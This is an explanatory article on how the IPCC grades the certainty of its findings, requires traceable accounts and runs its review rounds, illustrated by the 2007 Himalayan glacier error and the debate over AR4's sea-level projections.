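# IPCC traceable accounts and review rounds, and their use for AI risk assessments

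## How the IPCC grades certainty and reviews its drafts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme established it in 1988, and it has 195 member states. It publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, according to the IPCC (2026), in volumes from three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. The authors are volunteer experts who read and weigh published research. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the bureau of each Working Group selects them. For the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), now in progress, EnviroNews Nigeria, in *Seventh Assessment Report*, counted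 193 authors and review editors from 62 countries in Working Group I, 40% of them new to the IPCC.

An IPCC assessment condenses thousands of papers of uneven quality into a few pages for ministers and officials, who need to know how sure the authors are and why. IPCC authors therefore grade the certainty of their key findings in a fixed vocabulary called calibrated language. They explain how they reached each grade in the chapter itself, and this explanation is called the traceable account. Outside experts and governments then comment on successive drafts. People writing international reports on AI risk now face much the same task, but with a younger literature.

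### The 2010 Guidance Note

The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's current scales for grading certainty. It came out of a meeting that the co-chairs of the three Working Groups convened in California in July 2010. The IPCC kept it in force for the Sixth Assessment (AR6). The note itself did not go through formal IPCC review.

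Authors first consider the type (theory, observations, models, expert judgment), amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind a possible finding, and rate that evidence as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work produce the same result. The authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* describes agreement in the earlier version of the scale as the level of concurrence in the literature on a finding. Agreement can be high even when evidence is limited, for instance when a few small studies support an undisputed explanation.

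The two ratings, for evidence and agreement, form a grid of nine squares, and the square determines what authors may report. "Summary terms" in the table means the ratings themselves, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement".

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or probability |
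| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms |
| **Low agreement** | Summary terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms |

For the three squares without a rule, authors have only a general remark that some combinations may not support a confidence level.

Confidence combines the ratings for evidence and agreement into one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. It rises as evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases, but there is no formula, so two teams could give different levels to the same combination and both be within the guidance. Under the guidance, authors should reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern and carefully explain why they present such findings.

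IPCC confidence levels used to be probabilities but no longer are. In the notes that the IPCC (2005) issued for the Fourth Assessment (AR4), "high confidence" meant about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, "medium" about 5 out of 10 and "low" about 2 out of 10. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the numbers. This was in line with advice from the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, against putting subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. For example, no one can check whether statements like "warming will harm mountain tourism" come true eight times in ten until someone defines what counts as harm.

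Probabilities belong to the likelihood scale, which authors use for well-defined outcomes.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use three terms from AR4: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap and have deliberately fuzzy boundaries. An outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", so a reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell how far above 66% the authors put the probability. "About as likely as not" means a probability around one half, and authors may not use it to express a lack of knowledge. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full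 probability distribution or a numerical range to any of these terms.

The confidence and likelihood scales can be used together. For example, one can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Under the criteria for probabilities, authors should have high or very high confidence in the underlying finding, and they then need not state that confidence. A "very likely" on its own in an IPCC summary therefore implies a judgment about the evidence that readers who don't know the rule will probably miss. Where evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors can omit both scales and state the finding as fact.

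Six criteria, lettered A to F, match the precision of a finding to what the authors know about the quantity in question.

| | What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or hard to measure | Summary terms only, with the governing factors |
| B | The direction of change but not its size | Confidence if possible, and how far they can rule out the opposite change |
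| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, with the assumptions behind the estimate |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, with the assumptions behind it |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution as a graph or percentiles, with its tails where possible |

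In 2005 the same letters formed a sequence, and authors went as far along it as they felt able. Under the 2010 version, they should choose whichever one conveys the most information. From D onwards they should also estimate the role of structural uncertainty, which comes from incomplete understanding of a system or from rival ways of modelling it. Experts tend to underestimate this uncertainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues also urge authors to report on the tails of the distribution, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible.

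### An invented finding

Suppose a chapter team wants to state that spring floods in a mountain river basin now peak earlier in the year than in the 1960s. The team has daily records from eleven rivers. Nine show an earlier peak, including all seven rivers without dams, but the records before 1975 have gaps. Two modelling studies that use the measured winter temperatures also produce earlier floods, and the physics is simple, since snow melts sooner after a warm winter. The team rates the evidence as medium because these independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion, but the most direct one is incomplete. One research group attributes the apparent shift to the way operators run the dams. The team still records high agreement, because every other published study accepts the shift as real and the undammed rivers show it too.

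That square of the grid allows a confidence level if the authors can assign one. Medium and high are both defensible, and the team chooses high because the evidence from the undammed rivers and the physical reasoning support each other. One modelling study estimates a shift of one to three days, and the other estimates two to four weeks. The team therefore knows the direction of the change but not its size, which is criterion B, and writes: "Spring floods in the basin now peak earlier than in the 1960s (*high confidence*)."

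Better models might later let the team give a range with a probability. The team could then move to criterion D, write that the shift is "*very likely* between five and twelve days", and omit the confidence level. To add that floods will come another week earlier if winters warm by 2°C, the team would grade that effect separately from the warming it depends on.

### The traceable account

Another team might have written "medium confidence" on the same evidence, and a reader of the one-line finding could not tell why this team did not. The traceable account is there to supply the reason. Mastrandrea and colleagues define it as a "description in the chapter text" in which authors evaluate "the type, amount, quality, and consistency of evidence and the degree of agreement". It may include:

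- the standards of evidence that the authors applied;
- how they combined or reconciled several lines of evidence;
- the assumptions on which the finding depends;
- an explanation of the critical factors.

For the floods, the team would explain how long and complete a river record had to be before they included it, how they weighed gauge data against model results, why they did not accept the argument about dams, and why they gave no figure in days.

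Mastrandrea and Mach (2011) trace graded language in IPCC reports back to the First Assessment. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, only Working Group I used it then, and Working Group II added confidence statements in the Second Assessment. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment, and asked author teams for a traceable account of how they had arrived at their estimates. The 2005 notes kept the phrase in their request for "a traceable account of the steps used to arrive at estimates" of uncertainty or confidence. In the Fourth Assessment, however, the Working Groups used different scales. Working Group I relied mostly on likelihood, Working Group II mixed likelihood and confidence, and Working Group III used only the terms for evidence and agreement.

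The 2010 revision changed the traceable account by requiring authors to explain, in the chapter, how they evaluated evidence and agreement for every key finding, whichever scale they then used. This gave the three Working Groups a common starting point. Researchers have since audited how consistently authors follow the requirement.

A traceable account can still leave out part of the reasoning. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay close to the values in earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the group discussion. They do not ask the team to keep or publish those notes, so an account can satisfy the guidance without showing how much the authors initially disagreed.

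A different objection, made in *Uncertainty*, is that when every key finding must have a grade, knowledge that is hard to grade is left out of the key findings by default. The main examples are small-scale anthropological studies and interpretive social science. Criterion A partly addresses this by letting a team publish a finding with summary terms alone, but the team must still fit such work into a scheme of evidence and agreement that suits measured quantities better.

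### The review rounds

Reviewers are the first outsiders to check whether a grade fits its evidence. For the current review, the IPCC's *WGI First Order Draft Mini Guide for the Expert Reviewers* (2026) invites comments on whether the chapter text supports the key findings in its executive summary and whether the confidence and likelihood wording is consistent with the evidence.

The IPCC (2013) sets the order of review in Appendix A to its governing principles. Before the formal rounds begin, the authors comment on one another's rough "zero-order draft". The first-order draft, the first complete version, goes to outside experts, normally for eight weeks and for at least six unless the Panel decides otherwise. Governments receive it for information only. Experts register themselves and declare their own expertise. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by a lead author of the AR6 Working Group I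 report, explains that the organisers turn away only those who cannot show any relevant qualification. That author remembers some very active reviewers with no scientific affiliation and no publications beyond blogs, a few of whom caught significant errors. Comments must be in English, and reviewers cannot stay anonymous.

After revising, the authors issue a second-order draft and a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version for governments. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. The authors revise again, and governments then receive the final draft and comment in writing only on the summary.

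In the final step, government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line, with authors present. Governments give the full report a weaker endorsement. They "accept" it, meaning that they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated its wording. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. The summary must agree with the chapters, but after acceptance, authors may also change a chapter where necessary to match the approved summary, and they must list such changes in writing.

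IPCC authors must respond in writing to every comment on the first-order and second-order drafts (IPCC, 2024). AR6 received 206,478 comments across all rounds and volumes. Unlike a journal referee, an IPCC reviewer can only propose changes, not recommend rejection. The authors may decline a proposal if they explain why. According to *Peer Review*, they typically decline because the comment falls outside the report's scope, no peer-reviewed literature supports it, or the reviewer offers no evidence.

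The drafts are confidential during review, and reviewers agree not to cite, quote or distribute them. The IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses on its website after the Panel has accepted the report and the authors have finalised it, so outsiders can read the whole exchange, but too late to influence the text.

AR7 is partway through this sequence. Experts reviewed the Working Group I first-order draft from 10 August to 2 October 2026, and the authors met in Arusha, Tanzania, in November, as Davies (2026) describes in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*. The publication dates are still in dispute because governments disagree over whether all three volumes should be ready for the next global stocktake, a UN review of progress on climate action that ends in 2028. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments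 had agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline until a meeting in Singapore in March.

### Review editors

Authors judge the comments on their own work, which is a weakness. The IPCC added review editors in 1999, after critics accused it of corrupting peer review by making late changes to a chapter of the Second Assessment. The charge was false, according to *Peer Review*, but the dispute drew attention to how loosely the rules described the end of the process.

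Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, usually including a member of the Working Group's bureau and an independent expert. They may not write or review the chapter they oversee. Under Appendix A, they help find reviewers, ensure that all substantive comments receive appropriate consideration, advise authors on contentious issues, and ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies. If significant scientific differences remain, review editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes them. They also submit a written report to the governments' session.

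The IPCC's *Guidance Note of the Role of Review Editors* (2017) set out how review editors would carry out these duties for Working Group I in AR6. They were to read every comment on their chapter and attend the two author meetings that followed the review rounds. After the first meeting, they reported on the main concerns and on any parts of the chapter that too few reviewers had covered. After the second, they reported on whether the authors had properly considered the earlier comments and whether the revised text reflected the controversies. Both reports were internal. A final report went to governments with the approval documents and covered significant differences of scientific perspective and how the authors had handled them.

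Review editors have no veto, because the authors alone are responsible for the text. The editors' role in checking the grades is not entirely clear. Mastrandrea and colleagues gave them an important role in keeping calibrated language consistent, but neither the list of duties in Appendix A nor the 2017 reporting instructions mention confidence or likelihood.

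## The Himalayan glacier error of 2007 and the reforms of 2010

The IPCC's best-known error appeared in 2007, in the Asia chapter of the Working Group II volume of AR4. Review editors, whom the IPCC had used since 1999, oversaw the chapter. In a short case study, IPCC (2007) stated that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others in the world and that, at the present rate, the likelihood of them "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The next sentence put their total area at 500,000 km² and predicted that it would "likely" shrink to 100,000 km² by 2035. The case study cited one source, a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

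The two sentences contradict each other, since glaciers that have disappeared cannot still cover 100,000 km². The areas are also impossible. *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) gives the area of Himalayan glaciers as about 33,000 km², so the ice supposedly left in 2035 would have covered about three times the area it already did. In the version now on the IPCC's website, which includes later corrections, the paragraph just before the claim gives the area as three million hectares, or 30,000 km².

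The probability wording did not fit the IPCC's scales either. "Likely" in the second sentence meant a probability above 66%. The more extreme prediction used "likelihood … is very high", which sounded stronger but was not defined in the guidance for AR4. The phrase combined a noun from the likelihood scale with a grade from the confidence scale. The Sunday Times took it to mean more than 90%, the definition of "very likely".

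### Where the date came from

In a 1996 paper, the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov estimated that all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2350. In April 1999, an article about the Himalaya in the Indian environmental magazine Down to Earth repeated this estimate but gave the year as 2035. The article also attributed the claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035 to a report by the International Commission for Snow and Ice. Syed Iqbal Hasnain, the report's only credited author, never published it, and it contains nothing resembling the quotation. Banerjee and Collins suspect that the journalist was recalling an interview with Hasnain, who later disclaimed the date.

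New Scientist also printed the 2035 date in 1999. WWF cited New Scientist, and the IPCC cited WWF. The Independent called this "grey literature at its secondhand greyest". Grey literature is material published outside peer-reviewed journals.

The citation was also wrong, because the WWF report does not contain the 500,000 km² figure. The wording of the IPCC passage and the table of glacier retreat beside it closely match text in the magazine Down to Earth, including an arithmetic mistake. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years from 1845 to 1966, or about 23 metres a year, but the magazine divided by 21 years and got 135. The IPCC table repeats the 135, although the WWF report gives the correct figure. Banerjee and Collins suggest that someone copied the magazine text into an early draft, perhaps as working notes, and that another author added the WWF citation later, when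 a reviewer asked for more sources. They call this speculation, but it is consistent with the WWF citation first appearing in the final draft.

Most of the IPCC's glacier specialists were in Working Group I, whose volume did not include the 2035 date. One of them, lead author Georg Kaser, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006.

### What reviewers wrote and what the authors answered

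The passage went through both rounds of review. Six experts read the section in the first round and none criticised the claim, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). The UN and the IPCC commissioned the Council's report after the error became public.

Two people who commented on the whole chapter came closer. In the IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005), Michael Brady of the Canadian Forest Service warned that some references seemed to be grey literature and gave a news-service item as an example. The authors promised to avoid grey literature from before 1995 and to collect copies of the rest, but the news item was still in the second-order draft's reference list. Louis Lebel of Chiang Mai University wrote that in places the authors seemed to be telling an "impacts story" regardless of contrary evidence, and they replied, "Noted with regrets."

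Reviewers made more specific comments on the second-order draft in 2006. The experts' comments below come from the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006). Banerjee and Collins describe Japan's comments, and the Council printed India's.

| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' answer | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Add retreat rates from outside Asia to show that Himalayan glaciers really are receding faster | "Revised the section" | The table still covered only Himalayan glaciers |
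| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | "Missed to clarify this one" | The contradiction remained |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Large glaciers in the Karakoram, in the west of the region, are expanding; four papers suggested | Could not get hold of the references; would consider them for the final version | The section cited none of them |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | Only one reference in the whole section | "More references added" | Two more references, one of them to WWF |
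| Government of Japan | Two comments questioning the probability of the melting | Appropriate revisions made | "Likely" added to the second sentence; "very high" left in the first |
| Government of India, on the draft Summary for Policymakers | A "very drastic conclusion" that needs a reference or should go | Boxes removed and regional statements shortened | Claim absent from the summary but still in the chapter |

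Fowler's comment could have changed the section most. One of the four suggested papers documented widespread glacier expansion in the central Karakoram in the late 1990s, after decades of decline. Another, a study in Nature on the risk of water shortages as the region's ice melts, would have better supported the authors' general concern. The authors said they could not obtain the papers, but the draft chapter's reference list already included one of them, a 2004 article by Archer and Fowler.

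The section received 16 comments from experts and governments in this round. The authors answered eight of them simply by noting a revision, but Banerjee and Collins found no change in the final text in five of those cases. India's objection had more effect, but only on the summary. The Hindu reported that the Council's findings also exposed weaknesses in the Indian government's internal review of the drafts.

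In August 2006, the Working Group II co-chairs and their support staff told the authors that they "haven't properly paid attention to the review comments". The reply was "Hopefully addressed this time". The authors then had until 8 December to complete the file of comments and answers to the review editors' satisfaction. The file has a column for the authors' notes but none for the review editors, so it does not show whether the editors objected to anything.

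The InterAcademy Council concluded that the authors had not properly evaluated their non-peer-reviewed source or carefully considered the comments from Saltz and Fowler. It also found that the review editors had not ensured that the authors dealt with Fowler's comment or that the text reflected the controversy. Workload was part of the reason. The Asia chapter drew 882 comments in the first round and 671 in the second, and Working Group II received more than 37,000 in total.

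### The IPCC's statement and the two inquiries

The claim stayed in print for nearly three years. In January 2010 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said there was not "an iota of scientific evidence" for it (The Independent). On 20 January the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and Working Group co-chairs acknowledged in a statement (IPCC, 2010) that one paragraph of a 938-page volume contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and had been written without properly applying the IPCC's standards of evidence. They expressed regret but defended the broader conclusion in the AR4 Synthesis Report that glacier loss would accelerate this century and reduce water supplies. They blamed a failure to check sources and did not mention the reviewers who had questioned the passage.

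The Dutch environment minister asked PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, to look for other errors in the eight regional chapters of the same volume. PBL examined the scientific basis of 32 summary statements on regional impacts, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental policy. The IPCC authors supplied information but did not help write the audit.

PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) found no errors that would undermine the main conclusions, but said the basis for some summary statements should have been more transparent. It also noted that the summaries tended to single out the most important negative impacts. Governments had agreed to this approach, but PBL wanted the next assessment to summarise the full range of impacts and their uncertainties. Its other recommendations included a public website for reporting possible errors and better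 support for generalising from case studies to whole regions. Pielke (2010), a policy researcher, considered the audit valuable but thought it contained an obvious error about hurricane losses in the United States.

Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, rejected the criticism of the report's emphasis on negative impacts. In Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*, he asked whether the authors should have stressed "trivial positive impacts" when the main ones were all negative. Expert reviewers had made a similar complaint about earlier drafts of the Asia chapter. In 2006, the co-chairs and support staff summed up that complaint as "All negative, no positive" and found that the second-order draft still tended to focus on negative impacts.

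In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. The review did not reassess the science. A committee of 12, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, met three times between May and July. It heard from IPCC officials and outside experts, conducted interviews and posted a public questionnaire. More than 400 people contributed. In its report of 30 August, the committee found the overall assessment process sound but in need of significant improvement. It could analyse the glacier case in detail only because the IPCC had kept and published the review comments and the authors' answers.

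### High confidence in vague statements

The Council found a different problem in the Working Group II Summary for Policymakers. Under the AR4 guidance, authors were meant to use the confidence scale mainly where the literature offered high agreement and much evidence, but they gave "high confidence" to a statement that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The Council traced this and several similar findings to a small number of unpublished studies. Ratings for evidence and agreement would have shown how weak the support was. The Council added that the words "up to" arguably made the statement certain to be true.

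Other findings were too vague for a confidence grade to mean much. The summary assigned "very high confidence" to the finding that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change". It assigned "high confidence" to a decrease in summer rainfall in Central and Eastern Europe, but did not specify when or under what change in climate. Many of its 71 conclusions on future impacts had the same gaps. "High confidence" then meant an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, which a vague enough statement can easily have under some set of circumstances. The Council feared that authors would favour statements that no one could refute.

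### What the IPCC changed

The meeting that led to the 2010 Guidance Note took place nearly eight weeks before the Council reported. The IPCC explained in an annex how the note addressed the Council's six recommendations on uncertainty.

| The Council's recommendation | What the 2010 guidance does |
|---|---|
| Lead authors should provide a traceable account of how they reached their ratings | Requires one in the chapter text for every key finding |
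| All Working Groups should use ratings for evidence and agreement in their summaries | Makes these ratings the basis of every key finding, but lets authors report confidence or likelihood instead |
| Authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and state their basis | Allows probabilities for well-defined outcomes when confidence is high or very high |
| Authors should not use confidence to put probabilities on ill-defined outcomes | Removes the numbers from the confidence scale |
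| Likelihood should appear in numbers as well as words | Defines the terms more explicitly and encourages numerical ranges where possible |
| Authors should use formal expert elicitation for key results where practical | Encourages it when appropriate |

The IPCC adopted the recommendation on traceable accounts almost in full. The Council had found it unclear whose judgments the AR4 grades reflected and how the authors had reached them. It also wanted lead authors to document that they had considered a range of scientific views, for instance by citing every paper they considered and explaining how they reached their conclusions.

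The Council gave more modest advice on review editors. It asked the IPCC to encourage them to "fully exercise their authority", which meant using their existing powers to see that authors considered comments adequately. It also proposed that review editors write a summary of the most significant issues soon after each review. Authors would answer those issues in detail and other substantive comments briefly, and would not have to answer editorial comments.

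The IPCC did not reduce the burden in this way and still requires authors to answer every comment. In AR6, Working Group I required internal reports from review editors, and the first of these was close to the proposed summary. *Peer Review* reports that support staff went back through the comments on both drafts during AR6 and made every chapter team answer any it had missed or deferred.

The Council also noted that the Working Group co-chairs, who are responsible for preparing the reports, selected the review editors. It considered a fully independent review desirable and suggested that a small expert group or an outside scientific body might oversee it. A chapter's review editors still usually include a member of the Working Group's bureau.

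### Would a traceable account have caught the error?

An honest traceable account of the 2035 claim would have had to describe the evidence as one advocacy group's report that relied on a magazine article, and explain why that report was given more weight than the peer-reviewed papers Fowler suggested. The 2010 guidance permits only summary terms when evidence is limited and agreement is low, so it would have ruled out assigning a likelihood. A reviewer with no knowledge of glaciers could have spotted the problem from such an account.

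However, the requirement might not have applied to the glacier claim, because it covers key findings and the IPCC's leaders located the claim in only two places, the case study and a box in the Technical Summary. The idea was also not new, since the AR4 guidance had already asked for traceable accounts. The IPCC told the Asia authors that their file of comments and answers would become "part of the traceable account", using the term more broadly than it did later. The Asia authors recorded revisions in that file that they had not made.

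Authors can also write a justification after the fact. When Hanson pointed out the lack of references, the authors added one that did not contain the figure it was meant to support. A traceable account written as hurriedly could have cited the WWF report as the basis for the claim, and it would have looked complete to anyone who did not check the report for the 500,000 km² figure.

A written account would therefore have made the error easier to find, but reviewers had already found enough to stop it. Someone still needed to compare the authors' replies with the revised text. Under the AR6 practice of following up on unanswered comments, the authors would probably have returned to Fowler's papers, which they had promised to consider later. That practice would not necessarily have caught the problem with the reply "Revised the section", because the comment had already been answered.

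## Antarctic ice and sea-level rise: an uncertainty left out of the range

The glacier error put a claim into AR4 that the evidence could not support. In the same assessment, Working Group I left the effect of faster-flowing ice out of its main sea-level figures. It knew that this effect could raise sea level more than its models projected, but it had no reliable way to calculate how much. It stated the omission openly, yet many readers quoted the figures without the warning.

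The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets lose ice when their surfaces melt and when their glaciers slide faster into the sea. Floating ice shelves hold many of these glaciers back. After the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in early 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up. The West Antarctic Ice Sheet alone could raise global sea level by about 5 m. Until the early 2000s, scientists put Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise close to zero, according to a review on the Antarctic Environments Portal.

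### The range in AR4

The IPCC's 2007 Summary for Policymakers gave sea-level ranges for six emissions scenarios. For 2090–2099, compared with 1980–1999, the lowest was 0.18–0.38 m and the highest 0.26–0.59 m. Readers merged them into a single range of 18–59 cm. The column heading read "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below said these changes were excluded because "a basis in published literature is lacking".

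The projections excluded only future changes in ice flow. They included the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003, held constant all century. Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean scientist who belonged to the German delegation at the approval session, broke down the figures on the climate science blog RealClimate (2007). In the highest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warmer water, 12 cm from glaciers, 3 cm from ice flow, and minus 3 cm from snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. The total was 40 cm, with no net contribution from the ice sheets.

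In the chapter, the IPCC authors compared three assumptions about the recent acceleration in ice flow:

- It persists unchanged, as in the published ranges.
- It fades over the coming decades, which lowers the projected rise by 0.02 m.
- It grows in proportion to global warming, which adds 0.1–0.2 m to the upper end of the range.

They called all three illustrative and said they could not assess the likelihood of any. They also declined to assign a likelihood to the published ranges, which covered 5–95% of the model results, because sea-level records were short and the methods for projecting land ice had poorly known uncertainties. The summary table nevertheless placed these ranges beside temperature ranges labelled "likely". The accompanying text mentioned the possible extra 0.1–0.2 m and added, "Larger values cannot be excluded".

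### How readers took it

The IPCC's expectations for sea-level rise barely changed between the Third Assessment of 2001 and AR4, while ice flow became more uncertain. Some news articles nevertheless reported that the IPCC had lowered its upper estimate from 88 cm to 59 cm. Rahmstorf showed that the two numbers measured different things. The 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, although not for a collapse in West Antarctica, which the IPCC then considered very unlikely this century. Without that allowance, the 2001 upper limit was 70 cm, and adjusting for AR4's slightly earlier end date and narrower probability range brought it down to about 62 cm, close to AR4's 59 cm.

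Readers could also wrongly assume that the sea-level projections covered the full range in the temperature column. That column's upper limit of 6.4°C included the extra warming that occurs as land and ocean absorb less carbon dioxide. The sea-level projections left out this feedback and covered warming only up to 5.2°C. Rahmstorf estimated that warming of 6.4°C would add roughly another 15 cm to the projected rise.

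At the approval session in Paris, the German delegation proposed removing the ice-flow estimate from the table and discussing it only in the text. That would have lowered the published figures slightly but made clear what they covered. No one supported the proposal. One reason the authors gave against it was that they could not recalculate the ranges quickly.

The German delegation also failed to get a warning from the chapter into the summary. The chapter authors had found that their estimates of the separate causes of sea-level rise from 1961 to 2003 added up to less than the observed rise, and they wrote that this "may imply an underestimate in projections".

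### The argument about consensus

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, so that policymakers anchor on the published numbers and overlook more extreme possibilities. The main figures in AR4 gave the impression that uncertainty had shrunk since 2001, and the Working Group I summary did not mention West Antarctica. The paper pointed out that the IPCC could have used other methods, including expert elicitation, to explore the risk. Grist reprinted much of the article, including the sea-level example, as *Climate change the limits of consensus*.

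They compared the case to the ozone layer. Early models of ozone loss left out chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted, but those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. The comparison shows that a whole field can leave out the most important process, but not that ice flow will turn out the same way. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, made a related argument about ice sheets, warning that excessive caution could "lock in future disasters" (Hansen, 2007).

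Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and several colleagues rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC authors to understate the risk, in a letter to Science, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). AR4 had stated that there was no consensus on how large rapid ice loss might be, and Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response* also attributes this point to Solomon and her colleagues. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that a caveat in the text does not balance a number in a prominent table, because people cite the number without the caveat.

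The authors had disclosed the exclusion, even in the column heading, but the news coverage shows that disclosure was not enough. Oppenheimer said in an interview with Peck (2007), *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that the IPCC had not presented the range together with the limits of the models, so reporters and officials took the range as complete.

### How the West Antarctic estimate disappeared

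The Third Assessment authors judged West Antarctica stable for this century and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for its longer-term ice loss. The AR4 authors gave no estimate for either period. To find out why, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer conducted ethnographic interviews and analysed IPCC documents for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). Oppenheimer had been an IPCC lead author and had already criticised the decision to give no estimate.

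The main cause was new observations showing that parts of the ice sheet were losing ice quickly. This contradicted the models behind the earlier judgment, and no better models were available. The IPCC's organisation made the problem worse. AR4 had new writing teams and a new chapter structure, and the authors struggled to combine evidence from different parts of the report. Other teams still published numbers when agreement was limited. Working Group II, for example, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in that range.

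No interviewee mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This counts against the simplest version of the 2007 criticism, in which authors with high estimates give in to the group. O'Reilly and colleagues thought that the AR4 authors may have been right not to force an agreement. The authors could instead have published the competing numbers and scenarios and said that they disagreed.

A requirement for consensus can narrow a range even if no one feels pressured. *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Oppenheimer, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues about assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and West Antarctica, develops this argument. They also described it in a Scientific American article, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. Suppose most experts think a value lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that values from 1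 to 10 are possible, so the group reports 1–10 and leaves out the higher values.

In the West Antarctic case, the experts agreed only that the ice sheet would probably disintegrate eventually, if not soon. They disagreed about how soon it might start, and some thought the data too weak for any short-term estimate. The book calls the wish to speak with a single voice "univocality". It adds that scientists may fear that overestimating a threat would hurt their reputations more than underestimating it.

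However, a group can report values that not everyone in it accepts. The AR4 authors published a wide spread of results for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, notes that observers and participants disagree about whether an IPCC consensus is the lowest common denominator or covers the full range of expert opinion. Guidance for AR6 asked authors to seek the "full range of views", but did not explain exactly what that meant or how to do it.

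### The range in AR5 and AR6

RealClimate (2010) reported that several assessments outside the IPCC, including one by the Dutch Delta Commission, had concluded that sea level could rise more than a metre by 2100. AR5 (2013) did include rapid changes in ice flow in its projections. *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (Yale Climate Connections, 2013) explained that this change and better modelling of ocean expansion and melting ice raised the projected range.

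| | AR4 (2007) | AR5 (2013) | AR6 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2090–2099 | 2081–2100 | 2100 |
| Baseline | 1980–1999 | 1986–2005 | 1995–2014 |
| Lowest emissions scenario | 0.18–0.38 m | 0.26–0.55 m | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Highest emissions scenario | 0.26–0.59 m | 0.45–0.82 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Grade | None | *Likely*, *medium confidence* | *Likely*, *medium confidence* |
| Rapid ice loss beyond the range | 0.1–0.2 m as an illustration; larger values not excluded | Up to several tenths of a metre (*medium confidence*) | Total rise approaching 2 m (*low confidence*) |

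The periods, baselines and scenarios differ, so the increases from one report to the next do not measure changes in scientific opinion alone. "Likely" also leaves up to a one-third chance of a value outside the range. According to *Figure TS.22* in AR5, only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on ground below sea level could push sea-level rise well above the range. AR5 could not quantify this contribution precisely but expressed medium confidence that it would not exceed several tenths of a metre this century.

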